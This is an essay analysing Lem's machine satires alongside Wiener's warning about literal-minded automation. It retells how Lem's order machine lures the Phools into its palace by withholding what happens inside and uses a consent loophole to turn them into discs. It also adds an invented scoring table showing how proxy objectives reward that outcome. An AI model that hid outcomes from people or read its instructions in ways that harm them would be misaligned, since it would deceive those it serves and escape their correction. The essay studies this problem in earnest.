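# Stanisław Lem's satires of machines entrusted with ordering society

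## Lem, his comic narrators and the idea of a machine that obeys too exactly

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer of science fiction, essays and philosophy. Readers outside Poland mostly know him for the novel *Solaris* (1961). Between 1953 and the 1980s he also wrote comic tales in which people ask a machine for order, happiness or safety and get it in a form they did not want. Most of these tales leave open how much of the trouble comes from the machines and how much from the people who gave the orders, and Lem does not seem to have settled the question the same way each time.

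### Medicine, cybernetics and the censors

Lem grew up in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv, Ukraine. The Nazi occupation interrupted his medical studies. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Lem, Stanisław*, he was Jewish and survived under false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, while the Holocaust killed most of his family. In 1946 he moved to Kraków and resumed his studies. He finished his courses in 1948 but skipped the last group of exams because new doctors risked years of army service, so he never held the MD that the encyclopedia gives him.

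In 1947 Lem met Mieczysław Choynowski, a philosopher and psychologist who ran a seminar on science for young researchers. Choynowski wrote to institutions in Canada and the United States asking for books, and among those Lem read there was *Cybernetics* (1948) by Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician at MIT. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system senses the effect of its actions and corrects what it does next, as a thermostat does. Lem had to learn English to read the book. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, quotes him on working through it slowly with a dictionary, like Champollion deciphering hieroglyphs.

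Lem's enthusiasm for cybernetics was awkward in Poland at the time. A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 called the field "a reactionary pseudoscience". Lem had tried to get some of it into his early novel *The Magellan Nebula* under the invented name "mechaneuristics", but the people deciding whether to publish the book recognized the disguise. After the political thaw of October 1956 he could write about cybernetics openly. *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (Jarzębski, 1977) explains that Lem's *Dialogues* (1957) treats society as a system of parts that pass information to one another, and traces serious disturbances in it to barriers to that flow. Lem used this model to discuss the defects of socialist society in particular.

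Science fiction gave writers in the Soviet bloc only limited protection from censorship. The novelist Jonathan Lethem takes the common view that it gave them some cover in *My Year of Reading Lemmishly* (2022), an essay for the London Review of Books, where he compares it to animated film, another form that censors did not take seriously. But in the *Magellan Nebula* episode, officials read a book for teenagers quite closely, and Lem later dismissed his first science fiction novels as mutilated by subservience to Soviet ideology. The comic tales fared better, and censors passed the first of them in 1954 as a satire on capitalism.

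### A lying traveller and two robot engineers

Lem wrote most of his machine satires within two cycles. *The Star Diaries* and the later memoirs follow Ijon Tichy, a space traveller who narrates his own adventures. Lem introduces him with mock pomp as the discoverer of eighty-three thousand and three new stars and a man to rank with Baron Münchhausen and Lemuel Gulliver. Jarzębski finds these two an odd pair of ancestors. Münchhausen is a cheerful liar who tells stories to amuse, while Gulliver, Jonathan Swift's traveller, visits invented countries that satirize real ones. Tichy inherits from both, so readers have to treat his reports with some suspicion and also look for the earthly target behind them. The individual voyages follow the model of Voltaire's philosophical tales, short adventures built to try out an idea.

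Tichy's role changes over the cycle. In an abstract of *Stanislaw Lem's Star Diaries*, Jarzębski (1986) describes him as the comic victim of other people's opinions in the early voyages and a mostly passive witness in the memoirs, where he meets one misunderstood genius of cybernetics after another.

*The Cyberiad* has no such narrator. It is a set of fairy tales about Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot "constructors", or engineers of almost unlimited skill, who are both friends and jealous rivals and often work for kings. Nearly everybody in their world is a robot, and they live in something like the Middle Ages, with knights, dragons and gallows. Jarzębski points to the comic hybrids this produces, such as "cyberhorses" and "electroknights", and argues that the crossing has a purpose beyond the jokes. A fairy tale assumes a fixed moral order, while ambitious science fiction looks for situations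 in which the old rules no longer work. The mixture suits stories about machines because wishes in *The Cyberiad* are granted by an engineer instead of by magic, and the engineer has to treat the wish as a specification for something to build.

The numbers of Tichy's voyages are a joke and do not follow the order in which Lem wrote them. The English translations also appeared out of order. The Twenty-fourth Voyage, the oldest of the machine tales, came out in an English collection only in 1982, eight years after *The Cyberiad*. Two of the dates below come from bibliographies, 1963 from BookBrainz's *V: (Tragedia pralnicza)* and 1961 from Telltale Books' *The Eleventh Voyage*. The 1961 date is a little doubtful, since Lem's translator Michael Kandel places the Eleventh Voyage before the Fourteenth, which he dates to 1957.

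| Tale | First published | In English |
|---|---|---|
| The Twenty-fourth Voyage | 1953 | *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* (1982), translated by Joel Stern and Maria Swiecicka-Ziemianek |
| The Thirteenth Voyage | by 1957 | *The Star Diaries* (1976), translated by Michael Kandel |
| The Eleventh Voyage | 1961 | *The Star Diaries* (1976) |
| The Washing Machine Tragedy | 1963 | *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* (1982) |
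| How the World Was Saved | 1964 | *The Cyberiad* (1974), translated by Michael Kandel |
| Altruizine | 1965 | *The Cyberiad* (1974) |
| In Hot Pursuit of Happiness (*Kobyszczę*) | 1971 | *View from Another Shore* (1973), an anthology edited by Franz Rottensteiner |
| Observation on the Spot (*Wizja lokalna*), a novel | 1982 | No English edition |

The last item has several English titles, including *On Site Inspection* and *Eyewitness Account*, because critics writing in English have had to translate the original themselves.

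### "How the World Was Saved"

The shortest of these tales is only a few pages long, but it contains most of the elements of the longer ones. This section uses four terms to discuss them. The *objective* is the result someone tells a machine to bring about. A *constraint* is a rule limiting how the machine may do it. The *delegators* are the people who hand a task or power to the machine. *Literal-minded optimization* means pursuing a stated goal exactly as worded, as far as possible, without regard to what the people who stated it wanted.

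Lem's official website, Lem.pl, carries Kandel's translation in full under the title *Lem at Amazon*. Trurl builds a machine that can create anything beginning with the letter n. It makes needles, noodles, neutrons and noses when he tests it, but refuses to make natrium, the Latin name for sodium. If foreign names counted, it explains, it could make everything there is, since any object probably starts with n in some language. The machine's limit depends on what things are called, and it keeps to that limit strictly.

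Trurl then shows off his machine to Klapaucius, who gets annoyed at the boasting and wants to see it fail. Klapaucius asks for Nature. The yard fills with naturalists, who publish heavy volumes, tear up each other's work and burn martyrs. Klapaucius says this is not Nature. He asks for Negative, and the machine makes enough antimatter to form a ghostly antiworld overhead. He grudgingly accepts this. His third order is "do Nothing!"

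Asked for Nothing, the machine sits still. Trurl says it has obeyed, and in the ordinary sense of the words it has. Klapaucius objects that he asked for Nothing with a capital letter, a "dynamic, aggressive Nothingness", and says he has won because the machine has merely been idle. (The joke works in both languages because the Polish for "nothing", *nic*, also begins with n.) Trurl protests that Klapaucius is confusing the machine. The machine replies that it knows perfectly well what Nothing is, and it starts removing things from the world.

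The first things the machine removes all begin with n. Some are creatures nobody has heard of, and others are familiar, such as nonsense, narrow-mindedness, neglect, nausea and nepotism. For a while the world looks better without them. Klapaucius tells Trurl not to worry, because the machine is only removing things that begin with n.

Klapaucius has misread the constraint. The machine can only carry out orders that begin with n, but one of those is "Nothing", which requires it to remove everything, whatever letter it starts with. The machine says that it began with n only out of familiarity. Soon other things are disappearing, among them the "worches" that used to fill the sky, and Klapaucius screams at the machine to stop. Before it comes to rest, the "zits" vanish from the sky too. He begs to have them back, but the machine can create only things that begin with n, so it offers him nonsense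 and nausea instead. In the story, the world has been full of holes ever since, which is why there is so much black between the stars.

The machine obeyed Klapaucius's order within the limit its builder had set, and in the sense Klapaucius had just explained at length, without malfunctioning or rebelling. Klapaucius wanted to win an argument, not to destroy the universe, and he picked a task he assumed the machine could not do.

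Lem's machine is a less pure example of a literal-minded optimizer than retellings of the plot might suggest. A thorough one would have made Nothing by eliminating everything at once, itself included. Lem's machine works slowly because, it explains, if everything vanished at once, nobody would be left to admit that it was an efficient and capable machine. It even demands that compliment from Klapaucius while the stars are going out. So the world survives because the machine is vain and because it stops when told to. The machine also chose the harmless reading of the order first, and Klapaucius talked it out of that reading.

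### Wiener's warning of 1960

Four years before this tale appeared, Wiener (1960) described the same kind of danger in earnest. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, begins by attacking the comforting popular idea that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Programs that played checkers were already learning to beat the people who had programmed them, after ten to twenty hours of play. Machines also worked faster than people could follow, so human criticism might come far too late to be of any use.

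Wiener then took examples from tales of magic. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and his son's employer sends him that sum in consolation after the son dies in the machinery at work. Wiener remarked that many such tales assume that the agencies of magic are "literal-minded", and the term "literal-minded optimization" borrows the word from him.

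His own examples were industrial and military. In one, a bottle factory runs on a program with a clear objective, maximum productivity, and no constraint tying output to sales. The owner may go bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a learning machine decides when to launch missiles. It must learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

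Wiener's conclusion had a condition that people often omit. If we use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere effectively once it has started, then we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly chosen purpose does less harm when somebody can see what is happening and step in. Wiener thought seeing the problem was at least as hard as stepping in. He compared the inability to see it to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but the patient cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Klapaucius fits this description rather well, since he can stop the machine by shouting at it but spends the crucial moments assuring Trurl that there is nothing to worry about.

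Wiener returned to the theme in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), published the same year as Lem's tale. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he asks what happens when we hand our decisions to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine".

The evidence does not show that Lem or Wiener took the idea from the other. Lem had certainly read Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*, but that does not show that he knew the 1960 article when he wrote about Trurl's machine. His first tale of a machine that delivers exactly what people ordered is seven years older than the article. There is also no sign that Wiener had read Lem. Both men could draw on the old stories about wishes.

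Wiener and Lem also put the fault in different places. For Wiener, disaster follows when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work together without fully communicating their purpose. Lem's machine, however, understands the whole quarrel, and when Klapaucius complains about the result, it tells him not to pretend to be a greater idiot than he is. Clearer communication would not have helped much, because Klapaucius ordered something he did not want, out of envy, from a machine whose powers he had not bothered to understand.

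## The Twenty-fourth Voyage: how a machine asked for order turns citizens into discs

Klapaucius gave his order on impulse. In "The Twenty-fourth Voyage", which Lem wrote about a decade earlier, the rulers debate for a year before giving theirs, and the engineer who takes the order asks them sensible questions. The machine still turns their citizens into discs that cover the planet.

The standard English version is in *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*. The New Yorker also printed the story, according to the catalogue of NC Cardinal, a group of North Carolina public libraries. Author Wars' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* lists a version under that title in a 1970 anthology of science fiction from socialist countries. The inhabitants, "Indioci" in Polish, are "Phools" in English, and the publisher's blurb on Bookmate calls their ruling council the "Plenum Moronicum". An early review, Kirkus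 Reviews' *Memoirs of a Space Traveler*, called the collection's satire sharp but "often heavy-handed", a criticism the names somewhat support.

Tichy finds the planet by accident. He rubs at a spot on his rocket's screen for four hours before he realizes that it is a planet. From the air he sees geometric figures all over the continents. On the ground he finds that they are made of shiny discs, each no more than half a metre across and as smooth as if turned on a lathe. He visits three large, handsome cities with nobody in them and no trace of war or natural disaster. He then comes to a dazzling palace on a stony plain, with a few inhabitants at the foot of its staircase. They have ten eyes each and a mouth in the middle of the forehead, and they are so busy admiring themselves in a row of diamond mirrors that they barely answer him, until one finally sits down and explains.

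Tichy learns almost everything from this one Phool, who is a biased witness. He is one of the last few priests and owners, the two classes that governed the planet, and he believes in its supreme law to the end.

### Full warehouses and starving workers

In the old days, the Phool says, everyone lived in harmony. The priests meditated on the Great Inda, the god who made the Phools. The owners set the taxes, taught the laws and looked after the factories, and the workers toiled in them. Inventors gradually improved the machinery until one machine with a few attendants could replace a hundred workers. Then a brilliant inventor built the New Machines, which needed no attendants. As the factories installed them, the workers lost their jobs and wages and began to starve.

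Tichy asks what happened to the profits. The Phool says they went to the owners, since the factories belonged to them. Tichy suggests making the factories common property, so that the New Machines would be a blessing to everybody. The Phool shudders, shuts all ten eyes and pricks up his ears to learn whether his companions have heard. Then he explains free initiative, the supreme law. Nobody may compel or induce a citizen to do anything, or even suggest it if he does not want the suggestion. The owners wished to keep their factories, he says, so taking them away would have been a monstrous violation of freedom.

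The New Machines made plenty of cheap goods and excellent food, but the workers bought none of it. Tichy asks whether they chose not to. The Phool replies that everyone respected the laws throughout. The law guarantees that a citizen may do what he likes with his property, but it does not specify how he is to get any. He says that the workers were completely free and that they died in great numbers.

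So the Phools already treated starvation as something that happens to free people before they had a machine to govern them. The order machine only has to continue this reasoning.

The council that tries to deal with the crisis includes priests and owners but no workers, and it meets for a year. It first considers punishing the inventor. One member, the author of a famous work on Phool law, wants to take away the inventor's crown of golden laurels and nine of his ten eyes, but the priests plead for mercy. The council then spends four months debating whether the inventor broke any decree by creating the New Machines, and splits into two hostile camps. When a fire in the archives destroys the minutes, no member can remember which side he was on, so they have to drop the subject.

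Next they ask the owners to give up the New Machines. The owners reply that the machines are cheaper and faster than the workers and that they dearly want to keep using them. Then somebody proposes a law requiring the owners to give the workers a fixed part of their profits. This would probably have worked, since the goods already existed and the workers lacked only the money to buy them. The proposal fails because Nolab, the archpriest, objects that giving people the means to live would demoralize them and degrade their souls.

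The council therefore had an answer several months before it sent for a machine. It looked for another because the first would have required sacrifices from its own members.

By now the goods have burst the warehouse walls and spilled onto the ground, and hungry crowds stand nearby, shouting threats. The priests tell them that they are defying the law and the Great Inda, and that mortifying the body lifts the soul. The workers are not persuaded, so the council posts armed guards.

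### What the council orders

The council sends for the inventor again, this time to ask for help. It tells him that the workers want to overthrow the planet's liberties and violate free initiative. The council does not think it has the strength to put them down, and it has concluded that even the best Phool is too prone to feelings and hesitation to decide anything this complicated. The inventor has six months to build a governing machine that reasons precisely and is perfectly objective and immune to sentiment and fear. It must be as impartial as the light of the stars and the sun. When it is ready, the council will hand over the power of government, which has become too heavy for the council's tired shoulders.

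When the inventor asks what principle the machine should act on, the council says free initiative, of course. The machine may not order citizens to do anything or forbid them anything. It may change the conditions they live in only as a proposal, and it must show them a range of possibilities to choose from freely.

The inventor points out that these instructions mostly concern how the machine should act, while he is asking about its purpose. The council answers that chaos threatens the state and disobedience is spreading, so the machine should bring supreme legality to the planet and establish perfect and absolute order.

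The inventor promises to deliver. Before he can leave, one of the owners stops him and asks that the machine work pleasantly as well as perfectly, and that its actions give people agreeable sensations that satisfy even the most refined taste. The inventor bows and leaves without a word.

In the terms used for the earlier tale, the commission has one objective, absolute order, and a constraint, the consent rule. The owner's request for pleasantness works as a second, vaguer constraint. *Nie być Indiotą* (roughly "Not to Be a Phool"), an essay by the Toruń literary scholar Wołk (2017), gives the machine's name as the *Dobrowolny Upowszechniacz Porządku Absolutnego*, the Voluntary Universalizer of Absolute Order. The name includes both the objective and the consent rule, and its Polish initials spell *dupa*, "arse".

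The inventor is the most careful person in the story, and he is right to separate the two questions. But he does not ask what the council means by order, and the council does not mention hunger, wages or the New Machines. It describes the symptom that frightens it, the rioting, and asks for the opposite. It also provides no way to test the machine on a small scale first or to take back the power it gives the machine.

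Lem may have had a comic model for a mechanical ruler. Tichy's list of fictional ancestors includes a chronicler from *The History of a Town* (1870), Russian writer Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin's satire about a town of fools. A Polish translation came out in 1953, the year Lem's story first appeared. One governor in the book has a music box instead of a brain, and although it sticks, he still puts the town's neglected tax arrears in order. Wołk links this governor to Tichy's Eleventh Voyage and wonders whether the book inspired the whole cycle. The Twenty-fourth, with its planet of fools under a machine, seems at least as close to it. The big difference is that Lem's order machine wins every argument, whereas Saltykov's governor is stupid.

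### Customers that cannot eat

The Phools declare a national holiday on the day the machine starts work. The senior archpriest blesses the machine, the council grants it absolute power over the country, and it gives a long whistle. For a week it runs day and night, shaking the ground for two hundred kilometres around. Then hatches open in its steel cylinders, and a crowd of small black automata come out, waddling like ducks, and spread over the planet.

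Wherever they go, the automata gather at the warehouses, ask politely for products and pay without complaint. Within a week the warehouses are empty. The automata also use what they buy. They put on brocade and satin, grease their axles with beauty cream and smoke tobacco. They read books and shed synthetic tears over the sad parts. They even imitate eating delicacies, though they run on electricity.

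The owners are delighted and say the inventor has made them a splendid machine. Their immediate problem was a shortage of customers, because they had stopped paying the people who used to buy their goods. The order machine supplies new customers who need no wages. It takes nothing from the workers, but it weakens their position because the owners, who had already stopped needing them as producers, can now do without them as buyers too.

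Lem does not explain where the automata get their money, but the machine evidently has enough to buy everything on the planet. It could have given the goods to the hungry without breaking the consent rule, since it would have paid the owners their price rather than taking anything from them. The council had rejected a levy on profits, but it had not told the machine to let the workers starve. The machine's instructions did not mention them. Only the workers are dissatisfied with its first week, and their language gets more violent.

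### The Rainbow Palace

The machine then collects marble, alabaster, granite, rock crystal, copper, gold, silver and jasper, and builds the palace that Tichy sees, with crystal windows and towers covered in golden scales. Pilgrims come from all over the planet to look at it. When the crowd is large enough, the machine announces that it will open the doors on the first of the month, and that every Phool, high-born or humble, may go in if he wishes and enjoy everything that awaits him. Until then, it asks them to restrain their curiosity.

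On opening day, silver trumpets sound and people pour through the doors in a stream three times as wide as the road between the two capitals. The stream continues for fifteen days, while bands play marches and the black automata carry endless trays of food and drink through the crowd. The machine can evidently feed the hungry when it has a use for them. Millions of Phools enter the palace and none comes out. A few people wonder aloud how so many can fit inside, but the music drowns them out.

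When only a few hundred are left on the staircase, somebody screams that the palace is a trap. Everyone runs, and nobody stops them. The next night some brave workers creep up to the building and see the rear wall open. A great heap of gleaming discs falls out, and the automata carry them off and arrange them in patterns on the plain.

The palace resulted from both the consent rule and the owner's request for pleasantness. The machine was not allowed to give orders, so it had to attract people, and the council had asked for an attractive machine. The workers had been starving for a year or more, and the machine did not tell them the one fact that would have kept them away.

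### The machine's defence

The priests and owners on the council have survived because they did not care to mix with the common people. They send for the inventor and get his son, who comes in rolling a large transparent disc. The son forbids them to insult his father, saying that he followed their instructions exactly and knew no more than they did about what the machine would do. As proof, he says that his father was among the first to enter the palace. The council demands to know where the inventor is, and the son points to the disc his father has become.

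The council members sing the national anthem to keep their spirits up and march off to confront the machine. The senior owner accuses it of deceiving them and breaking the law, and orders it to shut down its boilers and levers at once. The machine stops, the smoke clears, and a long silence follows.

Wiener argued that a bad purpose is most dangerous in a machine nobody can interrupt, but the Phools' machine does halt, at least briefly, when an owner tells it to. Lem leaves open whether it would have stayed off, and it soon swears not to rest until it has finished. Instead of testing this, the council argues with the machine and loses.

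The machine complains that its masters asked for order and now obstruct the work, because nobody has come to the jasper doors for three days. When they ask what order it means, it tells them to look at themselves. They have limbs sticking out all over, and some are tall and some short, some thin and some fat. They move about chaotically, stop to stare at flowers and clouds, and wander in the woods for no reason, with no mathematical harmony. The machine turns these flimsy bodies into solid, beautiful and durable forms and arranges them in perfectly regular designs that please the eye.

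The council protests that the machine is trampling on the law and killing people. The machine replies that it respects the law completely. It has used no force, anyone who did not want to enter the palace stayed outside, and those who entered did so on their own private initiative. It guarantees that these people will last for centuries.

The council members whisper among themselves and conclude that the machine has broken no law and that things are not as bad as they seemed. They would never have committed such a crime themselves, they reason, but the machine bears all the responsibility. It has also swallowed up great masses of workers who were capable of anything. The surviving priests and owners can now live in peace, provided they never go near the palace.

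### The night of the automata

This is a problem for the order machine, which must finish its task but may not order anyone through the doors. The people still alive all know what happens inside. So before they leave, it tells them that it has no intention of persuading anybody to do anything and that they will keep their full freedom of initiative. But anyone who wants his "neighbour, brother, acquaintance or other fellow man" to rise to the degree of Circular Order, it says, need only summon the black automata, which will come at once and, on his instructions, take that person to the palace. (The Polish is in Wołk.)

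Nolab sees the danger and tells the machine in a trembling voice that such matters depend on the will of the Great Inda, which takes a long time to discover. He proposes a delay of seventy years. The machine replies that, unfortunately, it has already drawn up detailed plans for the period after the last Phool. It expects Inda to like them too. It has not met him, and asks whether they could bring him along to the palace.

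By then nobody is there to answer. The priests and owners have gone home, and each sits indoors wondering who might hold a grudge against him and growing more frightened. The only defence they can think of is to call the automata first. That night they lean out of their windows and scream for the machines. Children have the automata take away their parents, and grandparents their grandchildren. By dawn, only a handful of the thousands of priests and owners are left.

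This result does not take much malice. If nobody calls, everybody lives, so two neighbours who trust each other have no reason to call. But one call is enough to kill. Suppose, as an illustration, that a Phool has 200 acquaintances, each with a 1 per cent chance of naming him. His chance of surviving the night is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Everyone can work this out and can see that the others are doing so too. Fear then raises the 1 per cent, which lowers the chance of survival further.

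At noon the machine tells them to curb their zeal. It has run out of designs and is closing the doors for a while to think up new ones, after which they may go on acting according to their free will. The Phool tells Tichy that this was two days ago and that the survivors have come to the staircase to wait.

Horrified, Tichy asks why they never rebelled and why they let the machine force them. The Phool leaps up in a rage. He says the machine respects free initiative and has done the Phools great service, since there can be no injustice where the law proclaims the highest freedom. He starts to say that nobody would prefer limits on his freedom to some glorious thing, but the jasper door screeches open before he can name it. He runs up the stairs with the others, shouting that he has no time. Soon afterwards a row of new discs drops out at the back, and the automata roll them away to complete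 an unfinished figure. The machine invites Tichy in, but he replies that he is not a Phool and runs for his rocket.

### A constructed example: scoring four societies

A small constructed example may help show how much of this follows from the commission. The numbers are invented, and Lem's machine never states a formula, though its complaints about limbs and wandering suggest what it looks at. The example scores 100 Phools at a random moment. Each earns one point for having the same shape as the others, one for being on his assigned spot in the pattern, and one for being still, so a society can score anything from 0 to 300.

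| Society | Same shape | On the spot | Still | Total | Does anyone use force? | Is everyone alive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed town: the automata buy the surplus and give it to the hungry, who live as they please | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | No | Yes |
| Drill: guards keep everyone at attention on marked spots | 0 | 90 | 80 | 170 | Yes | Yes |
| Sleepers: people accept a free bed and sleep for good in identical cases, laid out in patterns | 100 | 100 | 90 | 290 | No | Yes |
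| Discs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | No | No |

With no rules, the discs win. The consent rule, as the machine interprets it, removes only the drill, which was in third place, so the constraint the council insisted on does not change the outcome. Changing the weights of the three features does not change it either, because the discs have full marks on all three.

If we add a rule that everyone must stay alive, the discs, which scored 300, drop out and the sleepers win with 290. This is an improvement, because a sleeper might wake up one day, but it is hardly what anybody wanted. A further rule that citizens must be awake would remove the sleepers and leave only the fed town, which wins only because the list is short. A planner looking for high scores would soon think of paying hungry people to stand motionless on marked spots all day. Everyone would be willing, alive and awake, and the plan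 might score 190, far more than letting them live as they please.

The council plainly meant law and order, not geometry, but the discs would still score better if the machine counted crimes. The fed town will have a few every week and the discs will have none. Counting hungry people does not work either, since discs are never hungry. In a year of meetings, nobody on the council pointed out that the measure has to count living people who have enough to eat and can go where they like.

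### Order, consent and who pays

The most obvious fault in the commission is that nobody defines "order". The council roughly means that the workers should stop shouting, but the machine takes it to mean symmetry. The adjectives "perfect" and "absolute" do as much harm as the undefined noun. A machine told to restore *enough* order could have stopped when the riots did, but this one must treat every Phool who still strolls about looking at clouds as a defect to correct. The council asks the machine which order it has in mind only when the plain is already full of discs.

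The machine also misunderstands consent, and a better definition of order would not have fixed this. It assumes people consent as long as no one forces them. No one forced the millions who entered the palace, but they did not know what they were agreeing to, and many were starving and had just been given a meal. If the machine had told them what was inside, it would probably have had to settle for a plan they could accept, even if it still misunderstood order.

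A literal reading of its instructions would have stopped the order machine several times. The council told it to show citizens a range of possibilities, but it showed them only one. Free initiative, as the Phool recites it, forbids inducing people as well as compelling them, and free food and brass bands outside a palace are hard to see as anything but an inducement. The offer to collect people is worse, since automata that take a man to the palace because his brother named him are using force on him, whoever gave the order. The machine succeeds because nobody objects on these grounds. Its judges had spent a year ruling that starving workers were free, and they had become used to a very narrow idea of freedom. Literal-minded optimization explains the discs reasonably well, but it explains the legal argument less well, because that argument resembles a clever lawyer's.

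The fate of the last Phools is hard to blame entirely on deception. They know exactly what the palace does, and they run in without being dragged. By the usual standards their consent is better than anyone else's in the story. Still, their cities are empty, their families are lying on the plain, and the ruler of the planet has announced that it will not stop until it has finished with them. Bookmate's blurb describes inhabitants "docilely cooperating in their own destruction", which fits this group quite well but not the workers, who were rioting under armed guard until the machine offered them dinner.

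The third fault lies with the delegators, who accept a result that harms only other people. It does not explain the first discs, since the council had no idea what the machine would do. But it explains why the council wanted a machine after rejecting a remedy that would have cut its members' profits, why the owners praised the automata while the workers went hungry, and why the council found nothing illegal in the deaths of millions. If the workers had had seats on the council, or if the owners had joined the queue for the palace, somebody would probably have asked harder questions much earlier. Only a few minutes after the ruling, the machine's offer puts the council members in the same danger as everyone else, and by then nobody is left to defend them.

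Even Tichy does not behave entirely well. He asks good questions throughout, but when the Phool runs up the stairs he only calls after him, and then stays to watch the discs come out. In the magazine version, published at the end of December 1953 as the *Twenty-third* Voyage, he is colder still. He says nothing to the machine, thinks only that it is none of his business since he is not a Phool, and leaves. Wołk compared the two printings and found that Lem changed almost nothing but the ending for the book.

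## What the Twenty-fourth Voyage attacks: capitalism, Stalinism or the machine

The colder ending appeared in the weekly *Życie Literackie* ("Literary Life"), in an issue dated 27 December 1953 to 3 January 1954. Stalin had died in March 1953, but Poland was still a one-party state in the Soviet bloc, and censors had to approve everything printed there. Lem then included the story in a collection, *Sezam i inne opowiadania* ("Sesame and Other Stories"), which went to the typesetters on 19 March 1954. According to Wołk, who draws on Kamila Budrowska's study of the censorship archives, the three censors who reported on the book raised no objections and classed it as literature for young people. They found almost nothing in it except criticism of capitalism, especially in the United States.

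Wołk is astonished that they missed the parallels with Stalinism. Other readers have taken the tale as a warning about handing power to machines. All of these readings have some support in the text, but mostly in different parts of it.

### The case for the censors

The censors' judgment was understandable. Anyone who had attended a lecture on Marxism in 1953 would have recognized the first half of the story, in which workers starve beside full warehouses and the law protects only people who own property. When Tichy suggests common ownership of the factories, he is recommending the official policy of the Polish state.

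Lem may have meant Tichy's advice sincerely, since it would fit easily into his first science fiction novels. Jarzębski (1983), in *Science fiction a polityka*, describes those novels as pictures of a rosy communist future. In his view, Lem wrote them as though enlightened people would form a harmonious collective more or less naturally, and said little about how the politics would work.

*Sezam* also contained "The Twenty-sixth and Last Voyage", a crude satire on America, and a story called "Electric Subversive Ideas Detector". Jarzębski regards the Twenty-fourth Voyage as an allegory with an unclear target, and thinks readers who found it alongside these stories would naturally have taken it as anti-Western too.

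But this also makes the censors' verdict weaker evidence than it looks. They were describing the whole book, and fairly enough. Even the other stories may have followed the official line less closely than they seemed to. Wołk cites a 2014 article in which the literary scholar Agnieszka Gajewska counts *Sezam* among the first signs of the thaw, the loosening of political control after Stalin's death. Gajewska argues that the other stories exaggerate the formulas of official Soviet-style fiction until they become parody. She does not base this reading on the Tichy tales.

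Lem's later editing is better evidence of how he saw the Twenty-fourth Voyage. In the 1961 edition he dropped the Twenty-sixth Voyage, and the cycle's fictional editor, Professor Tarantoga, declared it a forgery on the basis of a nonsensical linguistic analysis. Wołk attributes the cut to the story's primitive anti-Americanism, which clashed with the tone of the other voyages and with the political changes of 1956. Lem kept the Twenty-fourth. He would probably have cut it too if he had also considered it anti-American propaganda, although he may have kept it simply because it was a much better story.

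The Twenty-fourth Voyage disappeared once, from the Polish edition of 1976, along with the Twelfth. A note signed by Tarantoga explains that a nickel-manganese meteorite smashed the finished type while the staff were at breakfast. Wołk doubts that the note is a joke about censorship, though it sounds like one, partly because the censors would not have let through a joke about themselves, and partly because the same edition also left out the politically harmless memoirs. He still has the impression that Lem was blaming somebody, perhaps an official or the publisher.

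### Aesopian language

Wołk's alternative depends on *Aesopian language*, a way of criticizing a regime indirectly to get past its censors. Writers in the Soviet bloc would move the action to another country, century or planet, and readers would work out what the story was really about.

Lem certainly disguised a political target in another story. Lem.pl's page on *Tale of the Three Storytelling Machines of King Genius* identifies the character Malapusticus Pandemonius as Karl Marx, hidden from the censors. In the story, people put his social theories into practice and get "chaos and carnage".

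A better parallel is the novel *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961), about a man lost in an immense headquarters of spies. Mojsak (2015), in *W labiryncie. Cenzorskie recenzje Pamiętnika znalezionego w wannie Stanisława Lema*, found that censors wrote seven reports on it, when one or two were normal. They released it only after Lem added a foreword that set it in the Pentagon. In an interview Lem said he had written the book "pretending that it was an anti-imperialist satire". He also dated the writing to 1953–1954, which would make it almost exactly contemporary with the Phools. His dates are unreliable, though, since he remembered the novel coming out less than a year later, not in 1961.

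An American or capitalist setting could be a disguise, and Lem knew how to use one. This makes it hard to decide what the Twenty-fourth Voyage is about, because a disguise has to make sense on its own to get past a censor. We would expect starving workers and sacred property whether Lem was sincerely attacking capitalism or using it to hide an attack on Stalinism, so the useful evidence has to come from details that the cover story does not need.

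Mojsak's archival research casts doubt on the idea that the censors were fooled. In his view, Aesopian language protected writers well, but mostly because censors judged camouflaged criticism too obscure or too general to do harm. Budrowska, whom he quotes, says that before 1958 officials recognized writers' tricks surprisingly often, described them clumsily and tolerated them. One of the three censors may therefore have thought of Warsaw while reading about the Phools but written about America, because a censor who mentioned Warsaw in a report would have had to act on it.

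Censors sometimes recorded political readings of Lem's stories. In June 1956 the Kraków censorship office reported that the Thirteenth Voyage seemed to be an allegory of conditions in Poland in the recent past, "and perhaps at present". It proposed holding the story back until head office decided. *Życie Literackie* printed it that September.

The method could also hide subjects unrelated to the regime. In *Zagłada i gwiazdy*, a study of the Holocaust in Lem's prose, Gajewska (2016) argues that Lem used allusions, comparisons and Aesopian language to put his experience of the German occupation into his science fiction, disguised as stories of space travel.

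### Wołk's evidence for Stalinism

Wołk's best evidence is the night when the priests and owners have each other taken away, which closely resembles a police state that encourages people to inform on their neighbours and relatives. The cover story would work without this scene. The Marxist idea that capitalists destroy one another through competition would not easily explain why they hand over their own grandchildren.

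He also finds official slogans in the machine's programme. Communist propaganda promised a "new man" and a "perfect order", and the machine promises perfect order and literally makes new, round people. A satire on American business would hardly need this either, since businessmen may exploit their workers but seldom want to change their bodies.

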